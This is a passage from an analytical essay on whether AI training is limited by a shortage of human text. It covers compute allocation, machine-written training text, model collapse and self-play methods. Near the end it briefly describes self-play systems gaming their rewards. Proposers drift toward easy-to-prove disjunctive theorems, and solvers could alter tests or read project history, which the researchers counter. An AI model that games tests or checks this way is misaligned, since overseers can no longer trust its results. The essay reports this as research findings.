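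The compute required is a further obstacle. The contest model of Mandal and colleagues has 18 parameters for every distinct token, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues' rule is one parameter for every 20 tokens. At the contest model's ratio, 10 trillion distinct tokens would require 180 trillion parameters, and 256 passes would take about 3×10^30 FLOP, more than 5,000 times the compute of Grok 4. Scaled up the same way, Kim and colleagues' ensemble of five models would take nearly 700 times Grok 4's compute, assuming sixteen passes for each model. Even if training compute grew fivefold every year, no training run would match the scaled-up ensemble before about 2029.

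Frontier developers therefore have nowhere near the unlimited compute that these experiments simulate. They can adopt the methods that need less compute now, such as stronger weight decay, a few more passes over the data, and a small ensemble distilled into one model. Each would gradually ease the data shortage without requiring a sudden discovery.

### Where the chips go instead

Final pretraining runs take up a small part of a laboratory's compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final training runs of released models such as GPT-4.5. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and basic research. Experiments used more of OpenAI's compute that year than final training runs and serving users combined, according to Epoch AI's review of its 2025 findings.

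The estimate combines press reports about OpenAI's spending with calculations of what each released model cost to train. Epoch AI counts only the run that produced the released version of a model and classes preparatory trial runs as experiments, so some of the remaining 90% was also pretraining, on a smaller scale.

Serving users also takes a large share of compute spending. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's 2025 spending at $4.1 billion for training and research compute and about $2.7 billion for inference (running finished models for customers), so inference took about two fifths of the total. These figures come from projections that the press reported near the end of the year.

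OpenAI has already shifted compute away from pretraining once. Each numbered generation of GPT had used about a hundred times the training compute of the one before, but GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI attributes this to better returns from post-training, the stage after pretraining that includes reinforcement learning. OpenAI could gain more by extending that stage on a smaller model than by pretraining a larger one. Epoch AI expected the dip to be temporary because the supply of compute was growing relative to the size of training runs, which left room for much larger runs later.

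This fits the weak form of the scenario, but it isn't evidence that text had run out. A new and better use for compute would have drawn chips away from pretraining even if text had been plentiful.

The supply of chips is still growing quickly, though more slowly than before. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had doubled about every nine months since 2024, or grown about 2.5-fold a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. OpenAI's compute budget has grown faster. Epoch AI reports that the company committed to spending about $50 billion in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Training compute has grown faster than either, at fivefold a year since 2020, so the largest training runs can keep up that pace only by using a growing share of the chips.

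Other uses are competing for that share. One is running agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the capacity for running agents, across all AI chips sold to date, had risen 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. Newer chips account for much of the increase, and Epoch AI expects the pace to slow. Reinforcement learning can also use this kind of capacity, because a model has to produce many attempts to learn from.

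### How fast chips could return to pretraining

Owners can also rent chips out to competitors. Epoch AI reports that SpaceX, which develops its own models, rents some of its data-centre capacity to Anthropic and Google. The scenario therefore depends on how low the return on extra pretraining falls, and how quickly owners could move chips back to pretraining if the return rose again.

In the Chinchilla example, a tenfold increase in compute still brings roughly 40 to 90% of its normal benefit when the text is fixed. Going from 100 to 1,000 times Chinchilla's compute lowers the loss by 0.023 if the text grows too. With the text fixed, it lowers the loss by about 0.009 on a single pass, and by about 0.010 with repetition and the 2023 limit on model size. Without that limit, and ignoring overfitting, the reduction is about 0.020.

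Instead of accepting that reduced return, a laboratory can move chips from pretraining to reinforcement learning or experiments until an extra chip is worth no more there than in pretraining. Training on a new source of data would then have to produce more value per chip than those uses as well. Developers may also buy less compute if data is short, which would make the surplus smaller.

A laboratory could move chips to final training runs quickly, because its managers can cancel experiments. If final runs take 10% of research compute, as they did at OpenAI in 2024, moving half of the rest to them would make them 5.5 times larger, which is about a year's increase at fivefold annual growth. Moving all of it would make them ten times larger, or about 17 months' increase. But the laboratory would have to give up experiments, including those it needs to make the new method work at full scale.

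Chips that serve customers are harder to reassign, since they bring in revenue. They may also be spread over many sites, while a large pretraining run needs chips with fast connections between them. Many more chips belong to other companies. Epoch AI estimates that the five AI developers with the most compute probably had access to less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Cloud customers, recommendation systems and smaller developers used much of the rest. A laboratory with a much better training method could try to rent some of that capacity, but it would have to outbid the existing users and wait for their contracts to end.

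## Can machine-written text take the place of human text?

A developer with spare chips can have a model write more text instead of training on the same text again. This was already common by 2025. *BeyondWeb* (2025), a study by the data-curation company DatologyAI, lists Kimi K2, Qwen2.5, Grok and GPT-5 among the models whose developers had reported heavy use of rewritten web text or clear gains from it. The important questions for the data wall scenario are how much human text such material can replace and whether its value could rise suddenly.

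### How models write training text

The most common method is rephrasing. A program instructs a small language model to rewrite a web page in a certain style, then adds the result to the training text. The facts come from the page, so the model needs little knowledge of its own. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) compared many such instructions. The four it introduced all produced better training text than the best human-text collection it tested. They turn a page into a mathematical word problem with a worked solution, a table with a question about it, a list of frequently asked questions, or a step-by-step tutorial.

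A model can also write from a topic instead of a page. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) drew keywords at random from Common Crawl and had a 7-billion-parameter model write textbooks about them, in chapters of about 450 tokens with explanations, examples and often exercises. The facts come from the model, so gaps in its knowledge and its mistakes carry over into the text. Microsoft Research Asia's *SynthLLM* is a compromise between the two approaches. It selects good web documents on a subject, recombines concepts from different documents into new questions, and has a model write the answers.

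Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Augmented Pre-Training*, leave each document unchanged and add reasoning after it. They ask a model to simulate the thoughts of an expert analysing the document, with a focus on the difficult parts. The reasoning tends to be longer for subjects such as mathematics and physics, so those subjects receive more of the training compute.

To imitate a data shortage, researchers used only 10 billion tokens of documents to train two models with 8 billion parameters, each for 40 billion tokens. One model trained on the plain documents four times. The other trained on the same documents with reasoning added, which made the text so much longer that the model went through it only once. The two models scored about the same at first, but then the first model's scores levelled off or rose slowly while the second model's kept rising, especially in mathematics.

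In a separate test with plentiful documents, both models trained on 100 billion tokens. Adding reasoning raised the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 19.2% to 50.1%, although the model trained on only about a third as many documents. But the reasoning came from an outside model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger reasoning model, so some of the gain probably comes from DeepSeek-R1's knowledge.

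Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining*, do without an outside writer. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Search the training text for pairs of related documents, such as a research paper and a program that implements its method.
2. Take a model already pretrained on that text and train it further to predict the second document of each pair from the first.
3. Give this model documents from the collection, have it write new related ones, and train a fresh model on the real and generated text together.

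Ordinary pretraining treats each document separately, so it makes little use of what two related documents have in common. The generated documents are also more than paraphrases. Given a page of San Diego coffeehouse recommendations, for example, the model wrote an essay mostly about espresso machines and coffee beans. The only outside help was a small model that measured how similar two documents were.

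### Can a model create information it lacks?

A model cannot write down what it does not know, so it may seem that generated text could never teach another model anything new. Information theory has an exact version of this objection, the data processing inequality. If a model learns about the world only from some original text and then writes more text, then

I(world; generated text) ≤ I(world; original text)

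where I measures how much the text reduces uncertainty about the world. Training on both texts gives a new model no facts that were missing from the original.

The inequality is correct, but it limits only a learner that extracts everything the original text contains, and real models extract much less. For example, a text might state only that 890 is the largest whole number n for which n + 10 divides n³ + 100. A model that sees just this question and answer can do little except memorise them. The missing steps are that the division leaves a remainder of −900, so n + 10 must divide 900, and the largest possible n is 890. Writing out these steps takes compute but no new facts, and a model that sees them can apply them to other problems. Wang and colleagues use an example whose answer is also 890.

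Models also learn facts poorly from a single phrasing. Yang and colleagues point out that a language model trained on "A is B" often fails to learn that B is A. A rare fact may appear on the web only once, in one order and one context, and rewriting it gives the model more ways to learn it. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which an 8-billion-parameter Llama model improved on a test of facts by training on its own rephrasings.

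Checking a model's answers can add information the model lacks. Suppose 60% of its answers are right, and a checking program accepts 95% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones. About 93% of the accepted answers are right, so the next model trains on better answers than the first one usually gives. This works best in mathematics and programming, where a program can often tell whether an answer is right. Checking whether a model's answers agree with each other is less reliable. *On-Policy Self-Training* (2026), which describes small models that train on problems they wrote themselves, warns that errors a model makes consistently still get through.

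Finally, training on text from a stronger model can give a weaker model information that its own training text lacked, and the gain can be large. But the developer with the strongest model has nothing stronger to copy, so this method can help other developers catch up but can't advance the frontier. The experiments that matter most for the scenario are therefore those in which the model generating the text has no outside knowledge.

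Yang and colleagues started with 10 billion tokens of real text, generated another 75 billion, and trained a model with 3 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens in total. Its average score on question answering was 2.3 percentage points higher than that of a model trained on only the real text, repeated 20 times. Training on 20 times as much real text would have raised the score by 5.5 points, so the generated text provided 42% of that gain.

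They repeated the test with 50 billion real tokens and a trillion training tokens. The generated text then supplied 48% of the gain for a model with 3 billion parameters and 58% for one with 6 billion, although the comparison here was with just under 10 times as much real text. When the gain was measured by how well the models predicted unseen web text, the generated text's share fell from 52% in the small experiment to 17% and 29% in the larger ones.

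In *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with rephrasing. They pretrained a rewriter on 5 billion tokens of educational web pages, then taught it to rephrase using 1,000 pages rewritten by a much stronger model. Those examples came to about 7 million tokens, so the rewriter could have picked up only a little of the stronger model's knowledge from them. It then rewrote the pages it had been pretrained on, and the researchers trained a new model of the same size on a mixture of the original and rewritten pages.

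At every model size tested, from 550 million to 3 billion parameters, models trained on the best mixture of original and rewritten pages predicted text better than models trained on any number of repeats of the original pages. The comparison counted the compute used for rewriting but not for pretraining the rewriter. At 3 billion parameters, more than three passes over the original pages made the model worse. With rewritten text, extra compute kept improving the model for longer. The best share of rewritten text rose from 13% with enough compute for 3 passes to 71% with enough for 24.

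These two experiments answer the strict form of the objection. They show that a model can write text that helps a new model of the same size, trained on the same human text, do better than repeating the human text would allow.

### How much human text does it replace?

Kim and colleagues give the most direct estimate of how much human text generated text can replace, because they compared it with a well-tuned baseline that repeated the human text. They trained models with 300 million parameters on 200 million tokens of web text and had a Llama model with 8 billion parameters rephrase each document up to 32 times. The loss on unseen web text fell from 3.55 to 3.41, the same improvement as having 1.48 times as much human text, and had nearly stopped falling by 32 rephrasings. The rephrasings averaged about 700 tokens each, so the Llama model generated some 3.7 billion tokens to match the benefit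 of 96 million additional human tokens, or nearly 40 for each.

They got better results by inserting reasoning between the parts of a document and treating the result as one long document. This worked as well as having 1.80 times as much human text, and it took about 14 generated tokens to replace each human token. Rephrasing and inserted reasoning also improved ensembles of several models, so a developer can combine generated text with the ensemble methods that help when the amount of human text is fixed.

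Most of the much larger figures in circulation measure how quickly a model trains. Kang and colleagues trained more than a thousand models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. A mixture of one third rephrased text and two thirds web text needed five to ten times fewer tokens than web text alone to reach the same loss. Because the web text in this comparison was unfiltered, rephrasing may have helped largely by cleaning it up. Models trained no faster on rephrased text alone than on web text, and textbook-style text alone was clearly worse.

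*BeyondWeb* reports that a model with 8 billion parameters needed 23 billion tokens of its data to match the accuracy reached with 180 billion tokens of lightly filtered web text, a factor of 7.7. The factor was 2.7 against the best public collection of rewritten text. DatologyAI, which published the paper, sells this kind of data preparation, so it has an interest in the result.

DatologyAI also tested whether generated text can make up for a shortage of data. A model trained twice on the same 10 billion tokens of good web text averaged 45.5% on 14 tests, and one trained once on 20 billion tokens averaged 46.2%. Replacing the second pass with rephrasings of the same pages gave 49.2%, and the company's full method gave 50.4%. Rewritten text appeared to beat new human text, but the rewriting models had trained on far more than 20 billion tokens, so they may have added outside knowledge.

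The style of the generated text also matters. Niklaus and colleagues found that training on web pages rewritten as tables with questions raised a model's reading-comprehension score by almost 19 points but lowered its score on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense. Some of the improvement therefore comes from training on text that resembles an exam, which wouldn't help with everything people want from a model.

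| Work | Generated text | Measured gain | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | 32 rephrasings of each document | as good as 1.48 times the human text | well-tuned repetition |
| Kim and colleagues | inserted reasoning | as good as 1.80 times the human text | well-tuned repetition |
| Yang and colleagues | new related documents | 42 to 58% of the question-answering gain from 10 to 20 times the human text | 20 passes |
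| Wang and colleagues | reasoning after each document | 3 times fewer training tokens | plain documents |
| Kang and colleagues | one third rephrased text | 5 to 10 times fewer training tokens | unfiltered web text |
| *BeyondWeb* | rephrased good web pages | 7.7 times fewer training tokens | lightly filtered web text |

### Does the benefit last at larger scale?

*Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models* (2025), the SynthLLM paper, found that error rates on mathematics problems fell predictably as models trained on more generated text, but the gains levelled off near 300 billion tokens, about 1% of what DeepSeek used for its largest model. Larger models needed less text to reach their best performance. A model with 8 billion parameters needed a trillion tokens, while one with 3 billion needed four trillion. The limit may differ in other subjects, and 300 billion tokens is still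 a lot of extra text for mathematics.

*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* gives a more pessimistic formula. It applies Muennighoff and colleagues' formula for repetition to paraphrases, except that R*, the most that extra tokens can add as a multiple of the human text, is no longer constant:

R* = K(D/N)^ρ N^σ

D is the number of human tokens, N is the number of parameters, and K, ρ and σ are fitted constants. For paraphrases, both fitted exponents are negative (ρ = −1.52 and σ = −1.30), so the ceiling falls as models and datasets grow. At 20 human tokens per parameter, unlimited paraphrasing would add the equivalent of about 7 times the original text for a 100-million-parameter model, but only 0.7 times for a 600-million-parameter model and about 3% for a 7-billion-parameter model. The last figure is an extrapolation, since the largest model in the experiments had 600 million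 parameters.

Roberts and colleagues dispute this. They trained two 22-billion-parameter models with the same amount of compute, one entirely on human text and the other on a mix containing 32% rewritten text. They then measured each model's loss in bits per byte, which is its prediction error per byte of text. Averaged over 16 collections of text, the loss was 0.983 for the model trained with rewritten text and 1.061 for the model trained only on human text.

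That is a large improvement, but it doesn't settle the question for frontier developers. The rewriter in this test was an outside model that had trained on far more code than the human text contained. One collection of code accounts for about a third of the average improvement. On C4, a standard collection of English web pages, the two models were practically equal.

Their test with a rewriter trained on the same pages rules out most outside knowledge, but it used only about 2 to 9 human tokens per parameter. The pessimistic formula also predicts substantial gains when text is that scarce. None of these experiments covers the frontier case, in which a very large model already has trillions of tokens of good human text and the rewriter has no outside knowledge. I expect a smaller benefit there, because Roberts and colleagues found that rewriting helped less with a different web collection,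 and they attribute this to the collection's better text.

### What generation costs

Roberts and colleagues count the compute for writing as well as for training:

C ≈ 6ND + 4N_w·s·D

N_w is the number of parameters in the rewriter, and s is the share of the D training tokens that it wrote. The second term covers reading the source and writing the new version. If the rewriter is as large as the model in training, rewriting a token takes two thirds as much compute as training on it. A small rewriter takes far less. For the model with 22 billion parameters, a rewriter with 1.7 billion wrote 32% of the text, which added less than 2% to the compute.

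Small rewriters also seem to work about as well as large ones. Niklaus and colleagues found that text from a generator with 1 billion parameters produced slightly better models than text from one with 27 billion. *BeyondWeb* reports little improvement above 3 billion parameters. Kang and colleagues found that generators with 8 billion parameters did better than those with 3 billion, but that 70 billion brought no further improvement.

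Niklaus and colleagues used a 1.7-billion-parameter model to write FinePhrase, a public collection of 486 billion tokens. This took about 14,700 hours of computing on H100 chips, or one hour for every 33 million tokens. An earlier collection of 400 billion tokens, written with a 70-billion-parameter model, took about 352,000 hours. At FinePhrase's rate, 10,000 chips could generate 10 trillion tokens in about 30 hours.

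Rephrasing with small models is therefore a poor candidate for the unlocking method in the scenario. It needs so little compute that developers never had to wait for a surplus of chips, and a surplus doesn't improve it much. Training on the extra text does use compute, but only while that text keeps improving the model.

### Model collapse

Shumailov and colleagues (2023, published 2024) described a more serious danger they called model collapse, in which quality declines as each generation of models trains on text from the one before. As *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* summarises it, repeated training on synthetic data erodes the tail of the distribution, which contains rare words, facts and styles.

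The loss starts with sampling. A phrase that would appear once, on average, in a body of generated text has a 37% chance of not appearing at all. If it doesn't appear, the next model has no example to learn from and will hardly ever write the phrase, so the loss tends to be permanent.

A bell curve shows how the losses add up. Suppose someone fits a curve to n samples, draws n new samples from the fitted curve, fits a second curve to those, and so on. On average, each fit loses a fraction 1/n of the variance, the usual measure of spread. After k rounds, the share that remains is

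(1 − 1/n)^k

With 100 samples per round, only 37% of the variance is left after 100 rounds, and eventually almost none.

The main reply is that developers don't have to throw the human text away. If each round's samples join the earlier ones instead of replacing them, the loss in round k shrinks to 1/(nk²), and the share that remains is

(1 − 1/n)(1 − 1/(4n))(1 − 1/(9n))…

With 100 samples per round, this never falls below about 98%, no matter how many rounds follow. Language is far more complicated than a bell curve, but the same reasoning applies because the rare phrases stay in the collection, where every later model can learn them.

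Filtering is the other common remedy. It can stop errors from building up if the check is reliable, but it can't bring back variety that the generator has lost. A filter that mostly keeps typical text would reduce variety further.

Some researchers doubted that keeping human text was enough. Kang and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Dohmatob and colleagues in which as little as 1% synthetic data harmed a small model trained on children's stories. In their own much larger experiments, adding rephrased text to web text caused no such harm at any scale they tested. A mixture with two thirds textbook-style text did worse than plain web text, although a mixture with one third did better after about 20 billion tokens. The difference between rephrased and textbook-style text makes sense, since a rephrased page keeps much of the variety of its source, while a textbook written from a keyword has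 only the variety the model provides.

Niklaus and colleagues also found that mixing human text with any of their four kinds of rewritten text worked better than using the rewritten text alone. They saw a loss of variety within a single round. Of 10,000 word problems written by one model, 7,619 began with the same word. Another model followed the instructions less reliably, and only 68% of a sample of its problems had complete solutions, but its more varied text was better for training.

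These experiments all cover one round of generation, so they give little evidence about a model that trains on its own text repeatedly, where errors could build up. Yang and colleagues found factual errors in 15.1% of the documents their first generator wrote and in 6.5% of those from their largest, compared with 1.8% of real documents. Larger generators trained on more text made fewer mistakes, but even with the largest, a second round would start from text with more than three times the error rate of real documents.

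### Steady gains or a threshold?

A generator must reach a certain size to rephrase text well, but developers passed that threshold years ago. Niklaus and colleagues found that a generator with 270 million parameters was too weak and that one with 1 billion was good enough. Beyond that point the returns change smoothly. Roberts and colleagues found that, with an outside rewriter, the best share of rewritten text rose from under 10% at 3×10^18 FLOP to 32% at 10^22. They also predicted the loss of their largest model with an error of only 1.1%, using runs with at most a thirty-third of the compute. A sudden change in the value of rewritten text would have made that prediction inaccurate.

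The gains are also small compared with the growth in demand. If training sets kept growing 2.4-fold a year, the 1.48- to 1.80-fold gains that Kim and colleagues measured would cover five to eight months of growth. Yang and colleagues' method might cover 15 to 18 months, if question-answering scores rise with the logarithm of the amount of text. Both estimates assume that results from small models hold for frontier models, which the evidence on scale gives some reason to doubt.

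Developers have also been benefiting from rephrasing for years. NVIDIA had a model rephrase two trillion tokens for a public dataset released in 2024, and other developers have since trained on it. Current models therefore already have part of the benefit, and a developer who adopts rephrasing now would mostly be catching up.

A sudden breakthrough would require generated text that keeps improving as the model writing it improves, and rephrased text doesn't. Written-out reasoning is more promising, because a model that reasons better can work out more of what a document leaves unsaid. This approach would still need a reliable way to tell good reasoning from bad, which is easiest to find in mathematics and programming.

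## Can self-play supply training problems without limit?

Self-play might keep improving a system after rephrased text stops helping, because the system can face stronger opponents or set itself harder problems as it gets better. Much of the hope for self-play comes from board games, where it worked without any human examples.

### Learning Go from random moves

AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, began by learning from human games. Its successor from Google's DeepMind laboratory, AlphaGo Zero, started from random moves and learned only by playing itself, as Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues described in 2017 in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*.

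For any position, a neural network gave each possible move a probability and estimated who would win. Before every move, the program used the network to explore 1,600 continuations, and this search usually found a stronger move than the network's own first choice. After the game, training adjusted the network to predict the winner better and to prefer the moves the search had found. Apart from a small term that keeps the parameters from growing too large, training reduced

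(z − v)² − Σ π log p

Here z is the result of the game (+1 for a win, −1 for a loss), v is the result the network predicted, and π and p are the probabilities that the search and the network, respectively, gave each move. The next search used the improved network and found better moves.

After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, which had taken months to train. After three days and 4.9 million games, it beat that version 100–0. A larger network trained for 40 days won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, a version that used some human data and had beaten top professionals 60–0 online. Silver and colleagues also trained the same kind of network to imitate human experts. That network played better at first, but the self-taught player overtook it within a day.

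AlphaZero used almost the same method for chess and shogi (Japanese chess). *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that it passed Stockfish, a champion chess program, after four hours and Elmo, a champion shogi program, in less than two. It played its training games on 5,000 of Google's own AI chips, so four hours came to more than two years of work for a single chip. Another 64 chips trained the network. Nearly all the hardware therefore went into making training data, which is what a developer with spare chips and no new text would like to do.

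Board games suit self-play unusually well. Their rules are exact, so a computer can play millions of games without simulation error, and each game ends with a result that nobody has to judge. The opponent is always about as strong as the learner because it is the same program. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, describe the resulting cycle, in which each round makes the program a little stronger and its games better training material for the next round. Even matches matter because the learner learns nothing from a result that was certain in advance. If the learner wins with probability p, the variance of the result is p(1 − p), which is largest at one half and zero when the same side always wins.

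The skill was narrow, however. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well.

### How strength grows with compute

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured how extra compute affects playing strength in self-play. Jones used the AlphaZero method to train about 200 models to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board, on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. On every board, strength followed an S-shaped curve as compute increased. At first more compute made no difference and the models played at random. Then they improved quickly until they levelled off at perfect play.

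In the steep middle of the curve, ten times the compute added about 500 points on the Elo scale, the rating system used in chess. A player with a 500-point lead wins about 95% of games. With twice the compute, a program won about two thirds of games. Jones points out that the odds are the same in a very simple game where each player draws as many random numbers as it has compute, and the highest number wins. Extra compute in Hex may similarly give a program more strategies to choose from.

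The middle of the curve looks steep partly because its horizontal axis shows compute in powers of ten. Each further gain of 500 points took ten times as much compute as the last, and perfect play took about seven times as much compute with each step up in board size. Jones found no sudden spikes that might have marked a key insight. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) cites similar scaling in the games Connect Four and Pentago. A developer with many spare chips could still make fast progress along such a curve by moving a lot of compute to self-play at once.

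### From opponents to problems

Most language tasks have no opponent to beat, so researchers have the model set itself problems instead. The usual loop has four steps:

1. In the role of proposer, the model writes a problem, and an automatic checker discards it if it is invalid.
2. In the role of solver, the model attempts the problem several times.
3. The checker marks each attempt as right or wrong.
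4. Training rewards the solver for right answers and the proposer for problems the solver gets right only some of the time.

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) built this loop around short Python programs. In two kinds of task, the model gets a program and has to predict the output for a given input or find an input that produces a given output. In a third kind, it writes a program to match several input-output examples, and hidden examples test whether the program is right. The answers are reliable because Python runs every program. The system rejects programs that crash, use risky software packages or give a different output when run again.

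If s is the share of attempts that succeed, the proposer's reward is

r = 1 − s if 0 < s < 1, and r = 0 if s is 0 or 1

A problem scores 0.875 if the solver gets it right once in eight attempts, and zero if the solver always or never gets it right. The only example the researchers supplied was a program that returns its input unchanged.

Self-play improved a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that Alibaba had specialised for programming. Its average score rose from 56.6% to 61.6% on standard coding tests and from 23.9% to 39.1% on mathematics tests. After self-play, the average of the two scores was 50.4%, compared with 48.6% for the best comparable model, which had trained on 57,000 curated problems.

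Much of this gain may come from ability the model nearly had already. Self-play raised the general version of the same Qwen model from 39.8% to 46.8%. Alibaba's version of that model, which had ordinary post-training to follow instructions, scores 46.7%. Self-play removed the need for human-made problems, which is useful when data is short, but on these tests it improved the general model only about as much as ordinary post-training did.

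Better starting models gained more. Among the programming models, the one with 3 billion parameters gained 5.7 points, the one with 7 billion gained 10.2, and the one with 14 billion gained 13.2. On tasks like those in training, the smallest model levelled off, while the other two were still improving after 200 training steps. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters gained 3.2 points, less than the 4.5 it gained from human-made problems.

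### Software and formal proof

*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025) replaced the small puzzles with real software. A 32-billion-parameter model worked in copies of existing code repositories. In one role it inserted a bug and weakened the tests that would have revealed it, and in the other it tried to repair the code so that the original tests passed. Its score rose by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, and by 7.8 points on the harder SWE-bench Pro. Throughout training it scored higher than the same model trained on human-written issues and tests.

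The repositories matter because they contain knowledge the model can't work out for itself. Wei and colleagues compare Absolute Zero to a person who can only run Python programs. That person could learn every detail of the language but nothing of what programmers have put into real projects. Their own method still depends on human-written code, though it needs no human-written problems.

A smaller test a year later found much less improvement. *SWE-growth* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applied the same method to a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, starting from 101 real issues. The model's score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 27.7% to 29.1%, a gain about as large as the variation between repeated evaluations. About a third of that gain came from a warm-up on examples from another model. The test doesn't refute the earlier result, because it had so few starting issues and only two rounds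 after the warm-up, but it suggests that the method depends on scale or on details of the setup.

Formal proof is the closest thing to a board game because a computer can check the result. Lean, a programming language for writing mathematics, accepts a proof only if every step is valid. *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (Chen and Li, 2026) shows that under certain assumptions self-play can make the number of proved theorems grow exponentially. The main assumption is that theorems form a well-connected network, so that a proposer moving at random between them keeps reaching new ones. But many of those theorems could be useless, and Chen and Li note that proposers tend to write needlessly complicated ones.

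Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, therefore gave the proposer a direction. They took 3,323 problems and a Lean model with 7 billion parameters, and for each problem the model hadn't yet solved, a copy of it wrote an easier, related one. Another copy, the guide, scored the new problem for relevance and simplicity. The solver then made eight attempts at every original and new problem in each round. To estimate where progress would end, they fitted an S-shaped curve:

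R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

R is the share of the original problems solved at least once after C attempts, R₀ is the share at the start, and A is the ceiling. M marks the middle of the climb, and B sets how steep it is. With self-play and the guide, the ceiling was 67.1%, about 7% higher than with reinforcement learning on the original problems alone. Self-play also solved nearly a tenth of the 1,346 problems that reinforcement learning never solved. The curve implies that a third of the problems would stay unsolved however long the run continued, though some of those may be unprovable because they were mistranslated into Lean.

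After 6.3 million attempts, the small model had solved more of these problems than a related model with 671 billion parameters. But the large model had only four attempts at each problem, or about 13,000 in total, and the small one had been training on the same problems. The comparison shows how much a model can improve on a fixed set of problems by training on them at length, but it doesn't show that the small model was better at mathematics overall.

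The run was long for this research but very small compared with frontier training. The model generated a little over 6 billion tokens. At 2N operations per token for generation and at most 6N for training, where N is the number of parameters, the total is roughly 3×10^20 FLOP, less than a millionth of the compute used to train Grok 4. The ceilings and failures in published self-play research therefore come from experiments with small models and little compute. Larger models might get past them, as the results by model size in *Absolute Zero* suggest, or they might run into the same problems later.

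### How self-play goes wrong

The proposer's reward measures how hard a problem is, but a hard problem can still be useless. When Bailey and colleagues removed the guide, the proposer drifted towards long theorems of the form "A or B or C", which rose from less than 10% of the problems to over 80%. Such a theorem is true if any one of its parts is true, so a proposer can probably make it look difficult while leaving an easy way to prove it. The solver had many more solvable problems to train on, yet it solved fewer of the original ones. The fitted ceiling fell only from 67.1% to 65.5%, not much more than the uncertainty in the fit. When the guide was removed and the proposer also no longer saw the unsolved problems, self-play did no better than plain reinforcement learning.

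In software, self-play problems can be too trivial. When Wei and colleagues simply told their model to insert a bug, it mostly made one-line changes, such as replacing a 0 with a 1. They got better problems by telling it to delete large pieces of code or undo past changes to the project. That improvement came from people thinking about what makes a good bug, not from the training loop.

Problems can also be too hard. Liang and colleagues had their model attempt each of 63 generated bugs four times. It failed every attempt on 47 of them and succeeded every time on 3. Their training method compares attempts at the same problem, so it learns nothing when all four have the same result. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of a mixed result is

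1 − p⁴ − (1 − p)⁴

This is 88% when p is one half but only 19% when p is 5%. A board-game program playing itself keeps p near one half automatically, but a proposer has to learn to aim for that value.

A stronger model solved 17 of the 47 bugs at least once in four attempts. Liang and colleagues raised their model's final score to 31.7% by training it on the stronger model's solutions to bugs like these and choosing problems more carefully. The stronger model scores 38.5%, so this method too has helped a weaker model move closer to a stronger one.

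Loss of variety is another cause of stalling. R-Zero, a self-play method from 2025, has a model invent mathematics questions and treats its most common answer as correct. *Multi-Agent Evolve* (2025) notes that R-Zero's published improvement covered only 45 training steps for the solver, while its own three-role method kept improving for more than 250. The solver in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) trained for 100 steps, and runs as short as these can end before any decline begins.

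Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, ran R-Zero for longer, using a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. Accuracy peaked in the fourth of 15 rounds and began to decline in the ninth. To see why, they trained a small model on each round's questions and answers and measured how much harder the next round's were to predict. By the third round, the next round's were no harder, so the proposer had stopped producing anything new shortly before accuracy peaked.

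The solver can lose variety too. In Bailey and colleagues' experiment, one common training method led the solver to give nearly the same answer each time it tried a given problem. It then solved each problem either always or never, which left the proposer with no reward to learn from. In another experiment with Lean, *CompassPlay* (2026) found that a proposer can learn to copy the problems it receives as examples. Rewarding novelty reduced the copying, and the method then solved as many problems as one that rewards difficulty, using 40% fewer chip-hours.

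Keeping the proposer fixed would prevent it from drifting, but in Bailey and colleagues' long run, the solver soon mastered every problem a fixed proposer could offer. In the shorter runs of *Absolute Zero*, leaving the proposer untrained lowered performance by only 1.4 points. Training the proposer therefore seems to matter most in long runs, which is also when proposers drift.

Self-play also depends on the checker. R-Zero's vote rewards a consistent mistake, so training makes the model repeat it even more often. Running real software is safer, but a solver could still alter the tests or look up the original code in the project's history, so Wei and colleagues restore the tests before scoring and delete the history. Lean is stricter still, but it confirms only that a proof matches the formal statement, not that the statement means what a mathematician intended. Bailey and colleagues used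 another language model to remove problems that looked faulty.

Finally, self-play with language models builds on pretraining and can't replace it. AlphaGo Zero could start from nothing because even a network with random parameters can play a legal game of Go, and one of the players will win, which gives it a result to learn from. A language model with random parameters would practically never write a working program, so it would have nothing to learn from. The rules of Go also determine everything about how to play it well, but a model can't learn biology or history from the rules of Python.

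### Does the skill spread?

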